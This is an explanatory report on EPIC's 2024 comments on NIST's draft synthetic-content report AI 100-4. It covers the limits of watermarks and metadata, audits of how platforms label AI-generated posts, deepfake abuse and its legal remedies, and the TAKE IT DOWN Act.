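# EPIC's comments on NIST's draft synthetic content report, AI 100-4

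## The draft report, the consultation and EPIC's filing

On 2 June 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sent the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comments on three draft documents about artificial intelligence (AI). EPIC is a public interest research center in Washington, D.C., that has worked on privacy since 1994 through advocacy, research and litigation. NIST is the part of the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It is not a regulator, so companies follow its AI guidance by choice or because a customer or another agency asks them to.

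One of the three drafts, NIST AI 100-4, covered synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio or text that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered. NIST released the draft on 29 April 2024 and published a final report under the same title that November. EPIC responded to all three drafts in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), which is 15 pages long without its appendices. The part on synthetic content is no more than a page long. In it, EPIC argued that watermarking is not sufficient and asked NIST to set out the limits of each technique.

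### Where the draft came from

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on the development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. In Section 4.5, the text of which is in the Federal Register (2023), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days to report to the White House on existing standards, tools and practices, and on ones that researchers might still develop, for six purposes:

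- authenticating content and tracking its provenance, meaning its origin and history
- labeling synthetic content, for instance with watermarks
- detecting synthetic content
- preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual or intimate imagery of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent
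- testing the software for all of this
- auditing and maintaining synthetic content

Within 180 days of the report, the Secretary had to develop guidance on authentication and detection. Within another 180 days, the Office of Management and Budget had to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate their own official content. The section did not require private companies to mark the images their models produce. The closest Biden came to such a requirement was asking procurement officials to consider changing the rules for federal contracts.

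NIST wrote the draft as a contribution to the Secretary's report, according to its *Synthetic Content* page. The report was due on 26 June 2024, at the end of the 240 days. In a formal notice of 7 May, NIST (2024) asked for comments by 2 June on AI 100-4 and three other drafts. The others were the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which lists risks of generative AI and actions against them; a plan for global work on AI standards (AI 100-5); and a guide to secure software development. EPIC commented on all of the drafts except the guide. Commenters had five weeks from the day of release, and NIST then had a little over three weeks before the Secretary's report was due.

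NIST had already consulted the public in December 2023, when it asked for information to help it carry out its tasks under the order. EPIC replied on the closing day, 2 February 2024. In its summary of that reply, EPIC (2024) listed malicious use of AI to harass, impersonate and blackmail among the risks that needed more safeguards, and called for firmer standards on transparency, accountability and data minimization (collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose). EPIC also supported watermarking standards at that point, with reservations, and its later criticism is easy to misread without knowing this. In the June filing it quoted its own February description of durable watermarks for end users as "a form—albeit imperfect—of risk-mitigating transparency".

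### What the draft covered

NIST's draft *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) describes methods, their uses and weaknesses, and open research questions, with appendices on existing standards and tools. Developers, platforms and publishers could still choose whether to adopt any of it.

NIST sorted the techniques into two families. Provenance data tracking uses watermarks or metadata to record where content came from and what has happened to it since. Synthetic content detection means working out whether AI made or altered a file. An analyst can read an existing watermark or metadata, run software that looks for other traces of generation, or add human judgment to the software's output. The families overlap because a watermark that people cannot see is useless without a detector. NIST thought detection tools were better suited to specialists at platforms and civil society organizations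 than to the general public, who may find the results hard to interpret.

The techniques varied in maturity. Provenance tracking was most developed for images, but even there adoption was low and mostly limited to well-resourced software and media companies. Text was by far the hardest case because it is much harder to change a word unnoticed than a pixel.

A separate chapter dealt with CSAM and NCII. NIST listed six measures there:

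- filtering the data on which developers train a model
- filtering what users put into it
- filtering the images that come out
- hashing confirmed abuse images, which means computing a digital fingerprint from each so that platforms can recognize copies without exchanging the image itself
- tracking provenance
- red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system produce forbidden material

Four of the six apply before an image leaves the generator. This fits NIST's distinction, early in the draft, between disinformation, which must spread to have its intended effect, and abusive imagery of a real person, which does harm as soon as it exists. A "made with AI" label helps voters who see disinformation more than it helps people depicted in abusive imagery.

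NIST wrote that none of the techniques "offer comprehensive solutions on their own", and it recommended combining several for high-risk uses such as election security. It had therefore already partly accepted EPIC's main claim about watermarking. The remaining disagreement was over how plainly, and where in the document, NIST should tell developers about the limits.

NIST listed seven requests for commenters at the front of the draft. It asked whether the survey was complete, whether the sections on "additional issues" adequately covered both social and technical concerns, what the state of the art was in provenance tracking, how to test and audit the techniques, and where new standards might help. One request specifically sought further technical mitigations for CSAM and NCII, and studies of how well they work, including the difference between open and closed models. EPIC wrote a good deal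 about abuse but did not answer that request.

### Watermarks and metadata: one image from creation to upload

Suppose an artist makes a picture with an AI image generator and posts it on social media. Information about the picture's origin can travel with it in two ways.

A watermark is part of the picture itself. An overt watermark is one that viewers can perceive, such as a semi-transparent logo. Anyone can crop out a logo that covers only a corner, but removing one that covers most of the picture may ruin the picture. A covert watermark is a change too slight to see, which only a detector can read. The simplest kind changes the last binary digit of the numbers that store the color of certain pixels. Developers can also add a watermark as the picture is generated. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine it step by step until it matches the user's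 request. A pattern hidden in that starting noise leaves a trace that someone with access to the model can later recover. Some watermarks carry a single bit of information, such as whether a particular system made the picture, while others can hold a date, an owner or an identifying number.

Metadata is information that describes the picture, stored in the same file or in a separate record. It might include the fact that an AI system made the artist's picture, the time it was made and, if the artist agrees, the artist's name. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so the generator can add a digital signature, which it computes with a secret key and others check with a matching public key. A valid signature shows who signed the metadata and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not prevent anyone from deleting the metadata.

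Then the artist uploads the picture. In NIST's ideal version, the platform has joined a common framework for provenance data, such as the specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, and everyone who sees the post can look up where the picture came from. In practice, NIST conceded, platforms often strip metadata on upload, partly for privacy reasons. This removes the signed record, however good the signature was. A covert watermark is more likely to survive because it is in the pixels, but that depends on the method. Compression, cropping or scaling can destroy the simple last-digit kind. More robust methods withstand more of these changes but sometimes reduce image quality. Viewers also need the right detector, which is often specific to one company's watermark and will sometimes be wrong.

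For these reasons, the final version of NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) suggests using both a robust covert watermark, which is likely to survive distribution, and signed metadata for those who receive it. NIST also divides the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption. The artist's picture lost its metadata during publication, but NIST notes that most of its measures address the other two stages.

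### How EPIC divided its 15 pages

Three people signed the filing: Grant Fergusson, an Equal Justice Works fellow at EPIC; Enid Zhou, its senior counsel; and Maria Villegas Bravo, a law fellow. They wrote as both participants and critics, noting that EPIC had joined the consortium of the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST.

EPIC argued in its introduction that NIST should treat the risks of generative AI and synthetic content as extensions of risks known from older AI and automated decision systems. The impact assessments, regular accuracy testing and red-teaming in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its 2023 guide for organizations that build or use AI, would then still work. EPIC said watermarks and other technical solutions had to fit into a wider social setting, because technical standards "cannot, by themselves, remedy the risks" of the technology. It also wanted incentives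 and accountability mechanisms strong enough that companies would adopt the whole framework.

EPIC's claim of continuity is in some tension with other parts of its filing. In the conclusion, EPIC wrote that generative AI does impose new risks beyond those in the framework, and in the body it asked NIST to add one. EPIC probably meant that the same remedies still apply even though some of the risks are new, which would be consistent. Even so, the claim is more convincing for a company deciding whether to release an image generator than for someone who receives a forged picture. An impact assessment may stop the release, but it gives the recipient no way to check a picture already in circulation.

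Part I, on the Generative AI Profile, takes up about nine of the 15 pages. EPIC asked NIST to sort the Profile's twelve risks by whom they harm and how, and to connect them to its existing categories. EPIC proposed changes to seven of the risks, on subjects including elections, labor and the environment. It also asked for a new entry on "data degradation", the flooding of the internet and training data with poor synthetic material. Part I also contains the requests about abusive deepfakes and data minimization.

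Part II, on AI 100-4, has two paragraphs totaling roughly 300 words on pages 12 and 13. In the first, EPIC recalled its February support for watermarking and cited research on removing and forging watermarks. In the second, it made its one concrete request, which was to add a column on limitations to the draft's overview table. Part II doesn't mention NCII. It mentions privacy only in half a sentence about training and input data, and makes no request about it.

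Part III is about AI 100-5, the plan for global engagement on standards. EPIC asked NIST to consult civil society, academics and affected communities in other countries as well as governments and standards bodies, and to help researchers get access to AI datasets and models.

EPIC attached two of its reports as appendices, *Generating Harms* (2023) and *Generating Harms II* (2024). The first takes up 85 pages and includes a chapter on harassment, impersonation and extortion.

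This division matters for judging what NIST did next, because EPIC labeled each part with the document it answered. NIST staff revising AI 100-4 would have found two paragraphs addressed to them. They could also have used the points on abuse and privacy from Part I, but no one had asked them to. Two days later, EPIC (2024) described the filing with the same emphasis in a short notice, which had a headline about risk classification and one sentence on watermarking.

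EPIC cared about the wording of guidelines even when they were non-binding. It argued that clear guidelines help judges, legislators and enforcement agencies see where companies are falling short, and that vague ones may give negligent companies language for resisting regulation.

### The other commenters and the report's later standing

NIST lists 48 submissions on AI 100-4, and EPIC's is one of 28 dated 2 June. Submissions came from firms that sell watermarking or provenance tools, such as Truepic and Verance, from Adobe and Intel, from the recorded music industry, and from groups that work against sexual exploitation, such as Thorn. Several other organizations concerned with privacy or digital rights also commented, including the World Privacy Forum, the Future of Privacy Forum and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Because so many organizations commented, a change between the draft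 and the final report that matches something EPIC wanted is weak evidence that EPIC caused it.

NIST's editorial board approved the final report on 18 November 2024, and the AI Safety Institute announced it two days later, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, by lawyers at Paul Hastings, describes the revocation as one of the administration's first steps against what the administration regards as regulatory obstacles. The revocation ended the duties in Section 4.5 of the order, including the duty to keep the follow-up guidance up to date. It did not in itself withdraw the final report, which had never been legally binding.

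NIST's publications catalog still listed *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* by Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues (2024) in July 2026, which shows little more than that NIST had kept the report on record. The institute that announced the report became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now called CAISSI. NIST's news page now features evaluations of Chinese models, work on AI agents and a new draft, with comments due in February 2027, on how much AI adds to what its users can do, but nothing on synthetic content.

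## EPIC's argument that watermarking is not enough

In Part II of the filing, EPIC repeated a point it had made to NIST in February, that watermarks make the use of AI more transparent. But it argued that some of the most popular methods of watermarking and labeling are not durable enough to rely on, so developers shouldn't assume that a watermark is adequate just because it is invisible and hard to remove. EPIC concluded that NIST should publish the limits of each technique, so that developers know when to combine several and when to add other kinds of safeguards.

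As evidence on durability, EPIC cited a University of Maryland study in which researchers found that people can remove watermarks from AI-generated images and add false ones to images. EPIC presented this as a problem even for invisible marks like those from SynthID, Google's watermarking tool. It also referred to watermarks in a file's metadata, which NIST treats as a separate technique.

The Maryland finding supports a narrower claim than the one EPIC drew from it. NIST's draft distinguishes between a robust watermark, which survives ordinary changes such as compression and cropping, and a secure one, which withstands deliberate attempts to remove or alter it. The study is about security, but EPIC's word "durable" covers both. A watermark that a determined forger can remove may still survive on millions of images whose makers don't try to remove it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), who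 work at Google DeepMind and were testing their own product, reported in *SynthID-Image* that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames, and that a variant of the system matched or beat other published methods at surviving common changes to an image. Even allowing for that interest, EPIC's claim about durability is more convincing for malicious users than for everyone else.

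A better reason than EPIC's for not relying on watermarks alone is that even a watermark nobody could remove would not help with images from a generator that never adds one. EPIC did not say this in Part II, but NIST came close in the draft when it noted that anyone with a model's source code can usually turn off the watermarking without retraining the model.

### The limitations column

EPIC asked NIST to add a column on "common use and context limitations" to the overview table on page 4 of the draft, as long as the column did not show malicious users how to get around a technique. The table had one row for provenance data tracking and one for synthetic content detection. Its existing columns covered example methods, current applications, current adoption and potential uses against harm.

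Here is how the row on provenance data tracking might have looked. The first four entries paraphrase the draft, and the last is an illustration compiled from limits that NIST named on other pages.

| Column | Entry for provenance data tracking |
|---|---|
| Example methods | Metadata recording, digital watermarking |
| Current applications | Finding out whether content is authentic and where it came from |
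| Current adoption | Mainly images and video, by well-resourced software and media companies |
| Potential uses against harm | Protecting intellectual property; showing audiences the origin and history of content |
| Common use and context limitations | Platforms often strip metadata on upload. Small visible watermarks are easy to crop out. Covert watermarks need the right detector, which sometimes errs. People with a model's source code can turn watermarking off. Genuine provenance data can accompany misleading content. |

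The last of these limits applies even when the technology works perfectly. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity's specification, distinguishes a file's history from whether its content truthfully represents events. A real photograph of one flood, posted as a photograph of another, can have a flawless history.

The draft already contained all of the limits in the illustration, some of them in table columns. Two detailed tables on covert watermarks, between pages 9 and 13, each had a column for risks and technical limitations. One table covered four features of content that a watermark can alter, such as individual pixels or the probabilities of words, and the other covered three ways of altering them. EPIC mentioned neither this coverage nor NIST's advice to combine methods for high-risk uses, which was directly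 above the overview table.

The new column would still have helped some readers. A manager deciding whether a company should label its images might read the first four pages and never reach a table on frequency coefficients. The detailed tables also dealt mostly with engineering matters such as computing requirements and image quality, whereas EPIC wanted to know what goes wrong in use. They covered only watermarks, while NIST discussed the limits of metadata in several pages of prose, so a reader could not easily compare the two.

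The overview table was badly suited to that comparison because it put watermarks and metadata in the same row. They fail for different reasons, and a developer who wants to combine them needs to know how their failures differ. To show the difference, NIST would have had to split the row, which EPIC did not request. The column was still a sensible small edit that would have put existing information where more people would see it.

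Most entries could easily have met EPIC's condition about malicious users. Platforms strip metadata and compression damages weak watermarks without anyone intending harm, so neither is secret. Deliberate removal is more sensitive, but a developer mainly needs to know that an attack exists and how often it succeeds. The draft already linked to research papers on attacks, which went further than the column would have.

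### Limitations in the final report

Section 2 of the final report no longer contains the overview table, so there was no table to which NIST could add EPIC's column. There, NIST explains that the best technique depends on who is using it, for what purpose, and how widely others use it. It adds that fully addressing the harms may require non-technical measures. NIST also added a warning to the summary that nobody has fully examined how well many of these approaches work, and that most may be years away from wide use on mobile devices. This is close in substance to what EPIC wanted, but a reader still can't look up a technique and quickly see its limits.

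NIST expanded the detailed material more. The two tables on covert watermarks kept their limitations columns and grew from seven rows to nine. The draft covered deliberate tampering in two paragraphs and a short passage on images, while the final report has a separate subsection on it that covers images, text, and audio and video in turn.

NIST writes that "most current watermarking schemes have been consistently found vulnerable" to removal. Researchers have proved that an attacker can reliably remove any image watermark that changes the original's pixels only slightly. Watermarks added while the model generates the image may be more secure, though researchers have defeated some of those too. Rewording text substantially reduces detection of its watermark in short passages, but only slightly in passages of more than about 400 words. NIST notes that attacks take some effort or computing power,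 and leaves open how much that deters people.

The final report also gives forgery more attention. The draft defined a secure watermark as one that resists removal and tampering, and the final report adds that it must resist the insertion of forged marks. NIST warns that people may start ignoring real marks if false ones become common, and that a forger could make an abusive image appear to come from a particular company's model.

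Another subsection covers the burden of needing a different detector for each company's watermark. Publishing the detectors would make checking easier, but it would also help people evade or forge the watermarks.

These revisions fit EPIC's argument, and the final report cites the same Maryland study. But many others commented, and NIST's staff also drew on research that appeared after the draft, so the match is not enough to credit EPIC. NIST's acknowledgments thank "the community" for comments without naming any commenter, and the statement that the report reflects public feedback was already in the draft. Evidence of EPIC's influence would be a NIST record that ties a change to a comment, or a change so distinctive that only EPIC was likely to have asked for it. EPIC's most distinctive request was the column, but NIST dropped the table it would have gone into.

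### What combining techniques can achieve

The purpose of the column was to help developers combine techniques, so it is worth asking how much combining them helps. Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that 1,000 AI-generated images carry both metadata and a watermark, that metadata survives on 60% of uploads and the watermark on 80%, and that the two fail independently. Then 400 images lose their metadata, and 20% of those, or 80 images, lose the watermark as well. The other 920 keep at least one signal:

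1 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.92, or 92%

A 92% rate is a good result from two mediocre techniques. But suppose the 1,000 images are harmful and half of them come from tools that don't mark their output. Then 500 never had a signal, and 92% of the other 500, or 460, keep one, so the overall rate is 46%.

Better watermarks barely help at this point. Raising the watermark's survival rate from 80% to 95% moves the overall figure from 46% to 49%, and a perfect watermark would get it to 50%. If the tools that make half of the unmarked images started adding both signals, the figure would rise to 69%.

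Assuming independence is also generous, because someone who wants to hide an image's origin will try to remove both signals. If every image that loses its watermark also loses its metadata, the metadata adds nothing, so the survival rate for marked images is 80% and the overall rate is 40%.

In its conclusion, EPIC asked for "complementary and redundant" strategies. A redundant strategy gives an image a second mark in case the first one fails, but this doesn't help with images that were never marked. Those need a complementary strategy, such as software that looks for traces of generation, or the filters and hashing that NIST discusses for intimate imagery. Detection software has weaknesses too. In the final report, NIST cites two studies that tested detectors on images from generators they had not been trained on. Accuracy was 61% to 70% in the 2023 study and 50% to 62% in the 2022 study.

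Security and governance researchers now recommend much the same thing as EPIC. According to the 2026 survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, signed metadata is evidence of origin, but nothing can be inferred if it is missing. The survey recommends using this metadata alongside watermarks, logs and contractual warranties.

### Whether marks and labels survive on platforms

Even if a signal survives the upload, the platform may not label the post. A platform's software typically checks a file for signals as it arrives, may add a label to the post, and often strips the metadata before anyone else can download the file. Viewers may therefore see a label on a picture whose metadata is gone, or no label on one that arrived with its metadata intact.

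The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test of both. Reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, the signed metadata that the Coalition's specification defines. They posted it on eight platforms, all of which removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to read.

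One clip is a tiny sample, but larger audits followed. The online publication Indicator ran two, and Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) ran another in *Drowning in AI Slop*, as part of a study of European Union law.

| Audit | What the auditors posted | What platforms labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 posts (33%) |
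| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67% each, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% (15 of 105 images) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten AI tools, making 59 uploads to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 36 uploads (61%): Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

Labeling has probably improved. Indicator's second audit found progress on every platform except Instagram. Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% by September is harder to interpret, because the auditors used different tools and Indicator found that even the upload device affected the result. Rijsbosch and colleagues also used few files and one account per platform.

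Many of the failures had nothing to do with durability. In the September test, files from one tool, Luma, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. Excluding those files, platforms labeled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%, so about a third of the uploads with a readable signal got no label. TikTok says it detects Content Credentials, but it didn't label either of the two files from OpenAI's tools, which both had them. IPTC, the press industry body that maintains a common standard for photo metadata, identified a similar gap in Indicator's March results. Meta's generator marked its images with a field from IPTC's standard. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognized some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube recognized none, apparently because they weren't checking that field.

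When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone. The exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read, including the SynthID watermark. These results were closer to what NIST had predicted, and they support its advice to pair signed metadata with a robust watermark.

Those signals have become easier to check. In 2025, according to The Washington Post, neither Google nor OpenAI let the public use its detector. A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues could use free tools from both companies. Other companies' marks are still hard to check. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

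The auditors made all the files used in these tests and did not try to disguise them. To see what happens to other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 recent posts from the four platforms and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 found with search terms such as "war", "police" and "politician", they identified 43 deepfakes, which they defined as realistic synthetic content that could pass as genuine. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a label, counting labels that the posters had added themselves. The deepfakes in the full sample of 500 had a median of 160,000 views.

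Forty-three is a small number, and the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. They also couldn't tell why a post had no label. The tool may never have marked the file, someone may have removed the mark, or the platform may have ignored it. A more durable watermark would help only in the second case.

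## Deepfake abuse and other harms in the filing

In its draft Generative AI Profile, NIST listed "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" as one of twelve risks. EPIC objected that NIST had concentrated on how people produce and access such material, and had written too little about why they make it and what happens to the victims. EPIC also asked NIST to widen the category to include fake videos and voice messages that may seem innocent but are used to force victims into degrading or exploitative circumstances. It complained that the draft Profile contained almost nothing about scams, blackmail and extortion.

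### A cloned voice

Scammers can feed the sound from a video of someone talking into a voice generator and use the imitation to extort money from that person's family. EPIC's *Generating Harms*, one of the two reports appended to the comments, lists a case in which scammers demanded $1,000,000 from a woman who believed they had kidnapped her daughter. It also describes callers who imitated a relative in jail and asked for bail money.

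Nothing in the recording would trigger a filter for sexual or violent content. Provenance data wouldn't help the mother much either, because a phone call has no image file or post to label, and she is unlikely to have a watermark detector. Her best protection is probably to call her daughter on another line. The voice generator's developer could also ask for proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning. So EPIC was right that a developer who screens only for obscene output will miss some serious abuse.

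The cloned voice belongs less clearly in the same category as NCII. EPIC put voice scams in a different chapter of *Generating Harms*, on information manipulation. Elsewhere in the filing, it asked NIST to merge two other risks into an information manipulation category, which would also cover scams. The safeguards differ too, since developers can block an image generator from producing nudes but can't block ordinary speech from a voice generator. If innocent content counts as abusive whenever someone uses it to exploit another person, the category includes a lot of ordinary fraud. EPIC's wording makes most sense where the fake leads directly to sexual abuse, for instance when someone poses as a friend to obtain intimate pictures.

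NIST lists 82 submissions on the draft Profile, including EPIC's. It approved the final version on 25 July 2024, less than eight weeks after the deadline. The final version shares its main title, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), with the older guide it supplements. NIST kept the abusive-content category to imagery, chiefly CSAM and NCII. The entry mentions declining mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts among the consequences of NCII, which partly addresses what EPIC wanted on victims. But NIST covered impersonation in a single sentence under information integrity, and mentioned extortion under data privacy as a possible result of exposed information.

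The closest match to EPIC's request is in the final AI 100-4, where NIST names voice cloning as a way of misleading people into fraudulent transactions. NIST had mentioned fraud and social engineering only in general terms in the corresponding section of the draft. EPIC had not directed this point at AI 100-4.

### Sorting harms by whom and how they hurt

EPIC also asked NIST to sort the Profile's risks at least by whom they harm and how. NIST's risk framework already had a figure dividing harms by their target: people, organizations and ecosystems. EPIC recommended two existing typologies for describing how people are harmed. One, by the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, lists seven kinds of privacy harm. The other, promoted by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini and her organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, lists three kinds of harm from algorithms.

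Suppose a man takes a photo from a female colleague's public profile, uses an app to turn it into a fake nude, and posts it where their coworkers will see it. The table sorts the possible effects on her by Citron and Solove's typology. Most of the examples are adapted from *Generating Harms*.

| Kind of harm | What could happen to her |
|---|---|
| Physical | Someone attacks her for bringing shame on her family |
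| Economic | She loses her job and has trouble finding another |
| Reputational | People think less of her, even after learning that the image is fake |
| Psychological | She feels violated and fears that her life is ruined |
| Autonomy | She stops speaking in public |
| Discrimination | The image reinforces prejudice against a group she belongs to |
| Relationship | Her partner believes that she has been unfaithful |

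Buolamwini's three headings are loss of opportunity, economic loss and social stigmatization. The lost job would come under the first two and the humiliation under the third. This typology fits the case less well because it suits automated decisions, such as hiring or credit decisions, whereas here other people treat her badly.

The exercise is useful because it shows which harms a safeguard doesn't address. A reliable "made with AI" label might reassure the victim's partner and employer, but she would still feel violated, and her coworkers would still have seen the picture. Taking the image down stops more people from seeing it but doesn't get her job back. A developer who thought only about harm to reputation could easily overrate labels. The typologies are less helpful for deciding what to do first, since they don't rank harms by severity or likelihood, and many AI risks would fall under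 most of the headings.

NIST adopted neither typology in its list of risks. In a footnote, it suggested grouping risks into technical failures, misuse by people (which includes abusive content), and effects on society or the wider ecosystem. This grouping sorts risks mainly by cause, so it doesn't answer EPIC's question about who gets hurt. NIST did link each risk to the characteristics of trustworthy AI in its older framework, and for abusive content these were safety, privacy and the management of harmful bias. That partly addresses EPIC's broader concern that companies might treat the Profile as a separate system.

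### Legal remedies in the appended report

EPIC's proposals for helping victims of deepfakes are mostly legal, and they appear in *Generating Harms*. The filing does not turn them into requests, and NIST could not have granted them anyway, because it has no power to change criminal or civil law. (The second appended report, *Generating Harms II*, is one that EPIC cites mainly on elections, data collection, data degradation and content licensing.)

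EPIC uses the case of the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub to illustrate the problem. In April 2018, a source alerted her to a pornographic video spreading online, into which someone had put her likeness. Her address and phone details leaked, and she received death and rape threats. At that time, making such a video required building and training a machine-learning model. EPIC notes that by 2023, anyone could produce fakes with a few images or a line of text.

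Several areas of law might help the woman in the example, but each has gaps. Many laws on nonconsensual pornography applied only to people who intended harm, and her colleague might say he made the image for his own amusement and never expected her to see it. A claim for publishing private facts requires private facts, but he started from a public photo and invented the rest. A claim that he portrayed her in a false and highly offensive way is stronger, though the First Amendment may limit it. If she were a politician or celebrity suing for defamation, she would also have to show that he knew the image was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If he had posted anonymously, she might never learn who to sue.

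EPIC therefore proposed lowering the level of intent that prosecutors must prove for sexual deepfakes. It also suggested extending copyright or privacy law to fictional depictions made with reckless disregard for their effect on the victim. It proposed stricter rules for authenticating evidence in court, and action by consumer protection agencies against commercial deepfakes. EPIC did not propose a general ban, which it thought might violate the First Amendment.

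EPIC also argued that victims could sometimes sue the companies involved. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that other people provide. In EPIC's view, a company that turns a harmless photo into a harmful image has materially contributed to the harm and should lose that protection. This argument is good against the maker of a "nudify" app but weaker against a site that only hosts the result, unless the site helped make the content unlawful.

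Watermarks and detection software are a small part of these remedies. EPIC had expressed doubts about such tools a year before the filing, writing that their effectiveness depends on responsible developers working faster than malicious ones. It was already looking mainly to the law to address abuse.

### The fake image and NIST's six safeguards

NIST's AI 100-4 covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in the same chapter, but only NCII depends on whether the subject consented. A nude image made with the subject's permission can be identical to one made without it, so neither software nor a human reviewer can tell them apart from the image alone. This problem affects each of the six safeguards.

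The app's developer could first have filtered the training data. To remove only NCII, the developer would need to know which people had consented. Removing all sexual images avoids that problem, but filters make mistakes. LAION-5B, a widely used dataset of images and captions, still contained some CSAM after being filtered for explicit and harmful content. Aggressive filtering also makes a model worse at innocent tasks. In the draft, NIST gave the example of a model that produces poor beach scenes because its developers removed all images of people in revealing clothes.

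Even perfect filtering of the training data might not be enough, because models can combine things they have learned separately. A model that has seen the woman only in clothes, and other adults nude, may still be able to produce a nude of her. NIST added a passage on this ability, called compositional generation, to the final report. It was one of NIST's most important corrections, because the draft had relied more heavily on clean training data.

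The next safeguard is to filter users' requests. A list of forbidden words can catch a request to undress someone, but users get around such lists by adding characters between letters or by describing something that looks similar. Trained classifiers are more flexible, though they depend on people who may disagree about what to forbid. The final report adds that keyword lists are likely to help less with NCII than with CSAM, because the wording of a request rarely shows whether the person depicted consented.

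An output filter checks the finished image and works best on obvious nudity. The developer has to choose how confident the classifier must be before it blocks an image. A 60% threshold misses fewer abusive images than a 90% threshold but blocks more harmless ones. A service that bans all nudity can accept those errors more easily than one that lets consenting adults make sexual images, where the classifier would have to judge consent. People who run an open-source model on their own computers can often bypass the filters.

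Once the image is online, platforms can use hashes to find copies. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays much the same after compression or a change of color, but it sometimes matches unrelated pictures, and people can alter an image to escape it. Some perceptual hashes also reveal enough for an AI model to reconstruct the picture, so a leaked database could expose the victims again. NIST notes in the final report that the choice of which NCII to include depends mainly on victims themselves, through services such as StopNCII.org. NIST also writes there that hashing "will prevent all harms", where the draft had "may not prevent", so it probably left out the word "not" by mistake.

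Provenance data could prove that the picture is fake, but NIST acknowledges in both the draft and the final report that there is little evidence on whether labels reduce the harm to victims. The final report adds that an abuser could put an AI watermark on a real image of child abuse, so that investigators give it less attention or fail to identify the child.

Finally, the developer could have red-teamed the app before release. Red-teaming finds weaknesses but doesn't fix them, and testers who rely on known prompts will miss new ones. A successful test for CSAM may also create illegal material, and NIST added a warning that companies had no legal immunity for this. Testers might avoid this problem by checking separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and realistic children, and whether it is good at combining concepts. Researchers don't yet know how reliably those results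 indicate that a model can produce CSAM.

Part II of the filing proposes no change to this chapter, but EPIC's broader concern for victims fits two of the research goals NIST added, which were to relieve victims of the burden of proof when they want an image removed and to notify them when someone has violated their privacy. NIST also called for shared lists of models built to generate abusive images. This is promising because it targets the tool, which may have thousands of users, as well as the individual image.

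### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has since changed victims' position more than NIST's revisions could, by passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is real or a realistic fake. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image in order to intimidate or extort someone is also a crime.

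This closes much of the gap over intent that EPIC described in 2023. The man who posted the fake nude can no longer avoid liability just by saying he meant no harm, if the post harmed his colleague. But the offense is publication, so it doesn't cover a man who makes the image and keeps it to himself. The Act also doesn't require the app's developer to prevent such images. It doesn't cover the cloned voice either, because it applies only to intimate visual depictions, so prosecutors would have to rely on fraud and extortion law.

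Platforms that host users' content had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. After a valid request from the victim, they have 48 hours to remove the image, and they must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties and can seek civil penalties. Cryptographic hashes are enough to find exact copies, but finding cropped or recompressed versions requires perceptual hashing. The word "identical" leaves open whether the Act covers those versions.

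The process also can't begin until the victim finds out that the image exists. Starting with her word is a practical way to handle consent, since she knows whether she agreed and the platform doesn't, but it also allows false requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned before the Act passed that the short deadline would lead platforms to remove lawful material without checking it properly.

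### Data degradation

EPIC proposed an entry on data degradation, arguing that poor-quality synthetic content was burying reliable information online and could make later AI models worse. The entry had little to do with individual victims.

On the first point, one example in *Generating Harms* is the technology site CNET, which had to correct 41 of the 77 stories it had written with an AI tool. That error rate is alarming, but it doesn't measure how much harder it has become to find accurate information. EPIC needed that kind of measurement to support its statement that AI content had "demonstrably worsened" the average user's experience.

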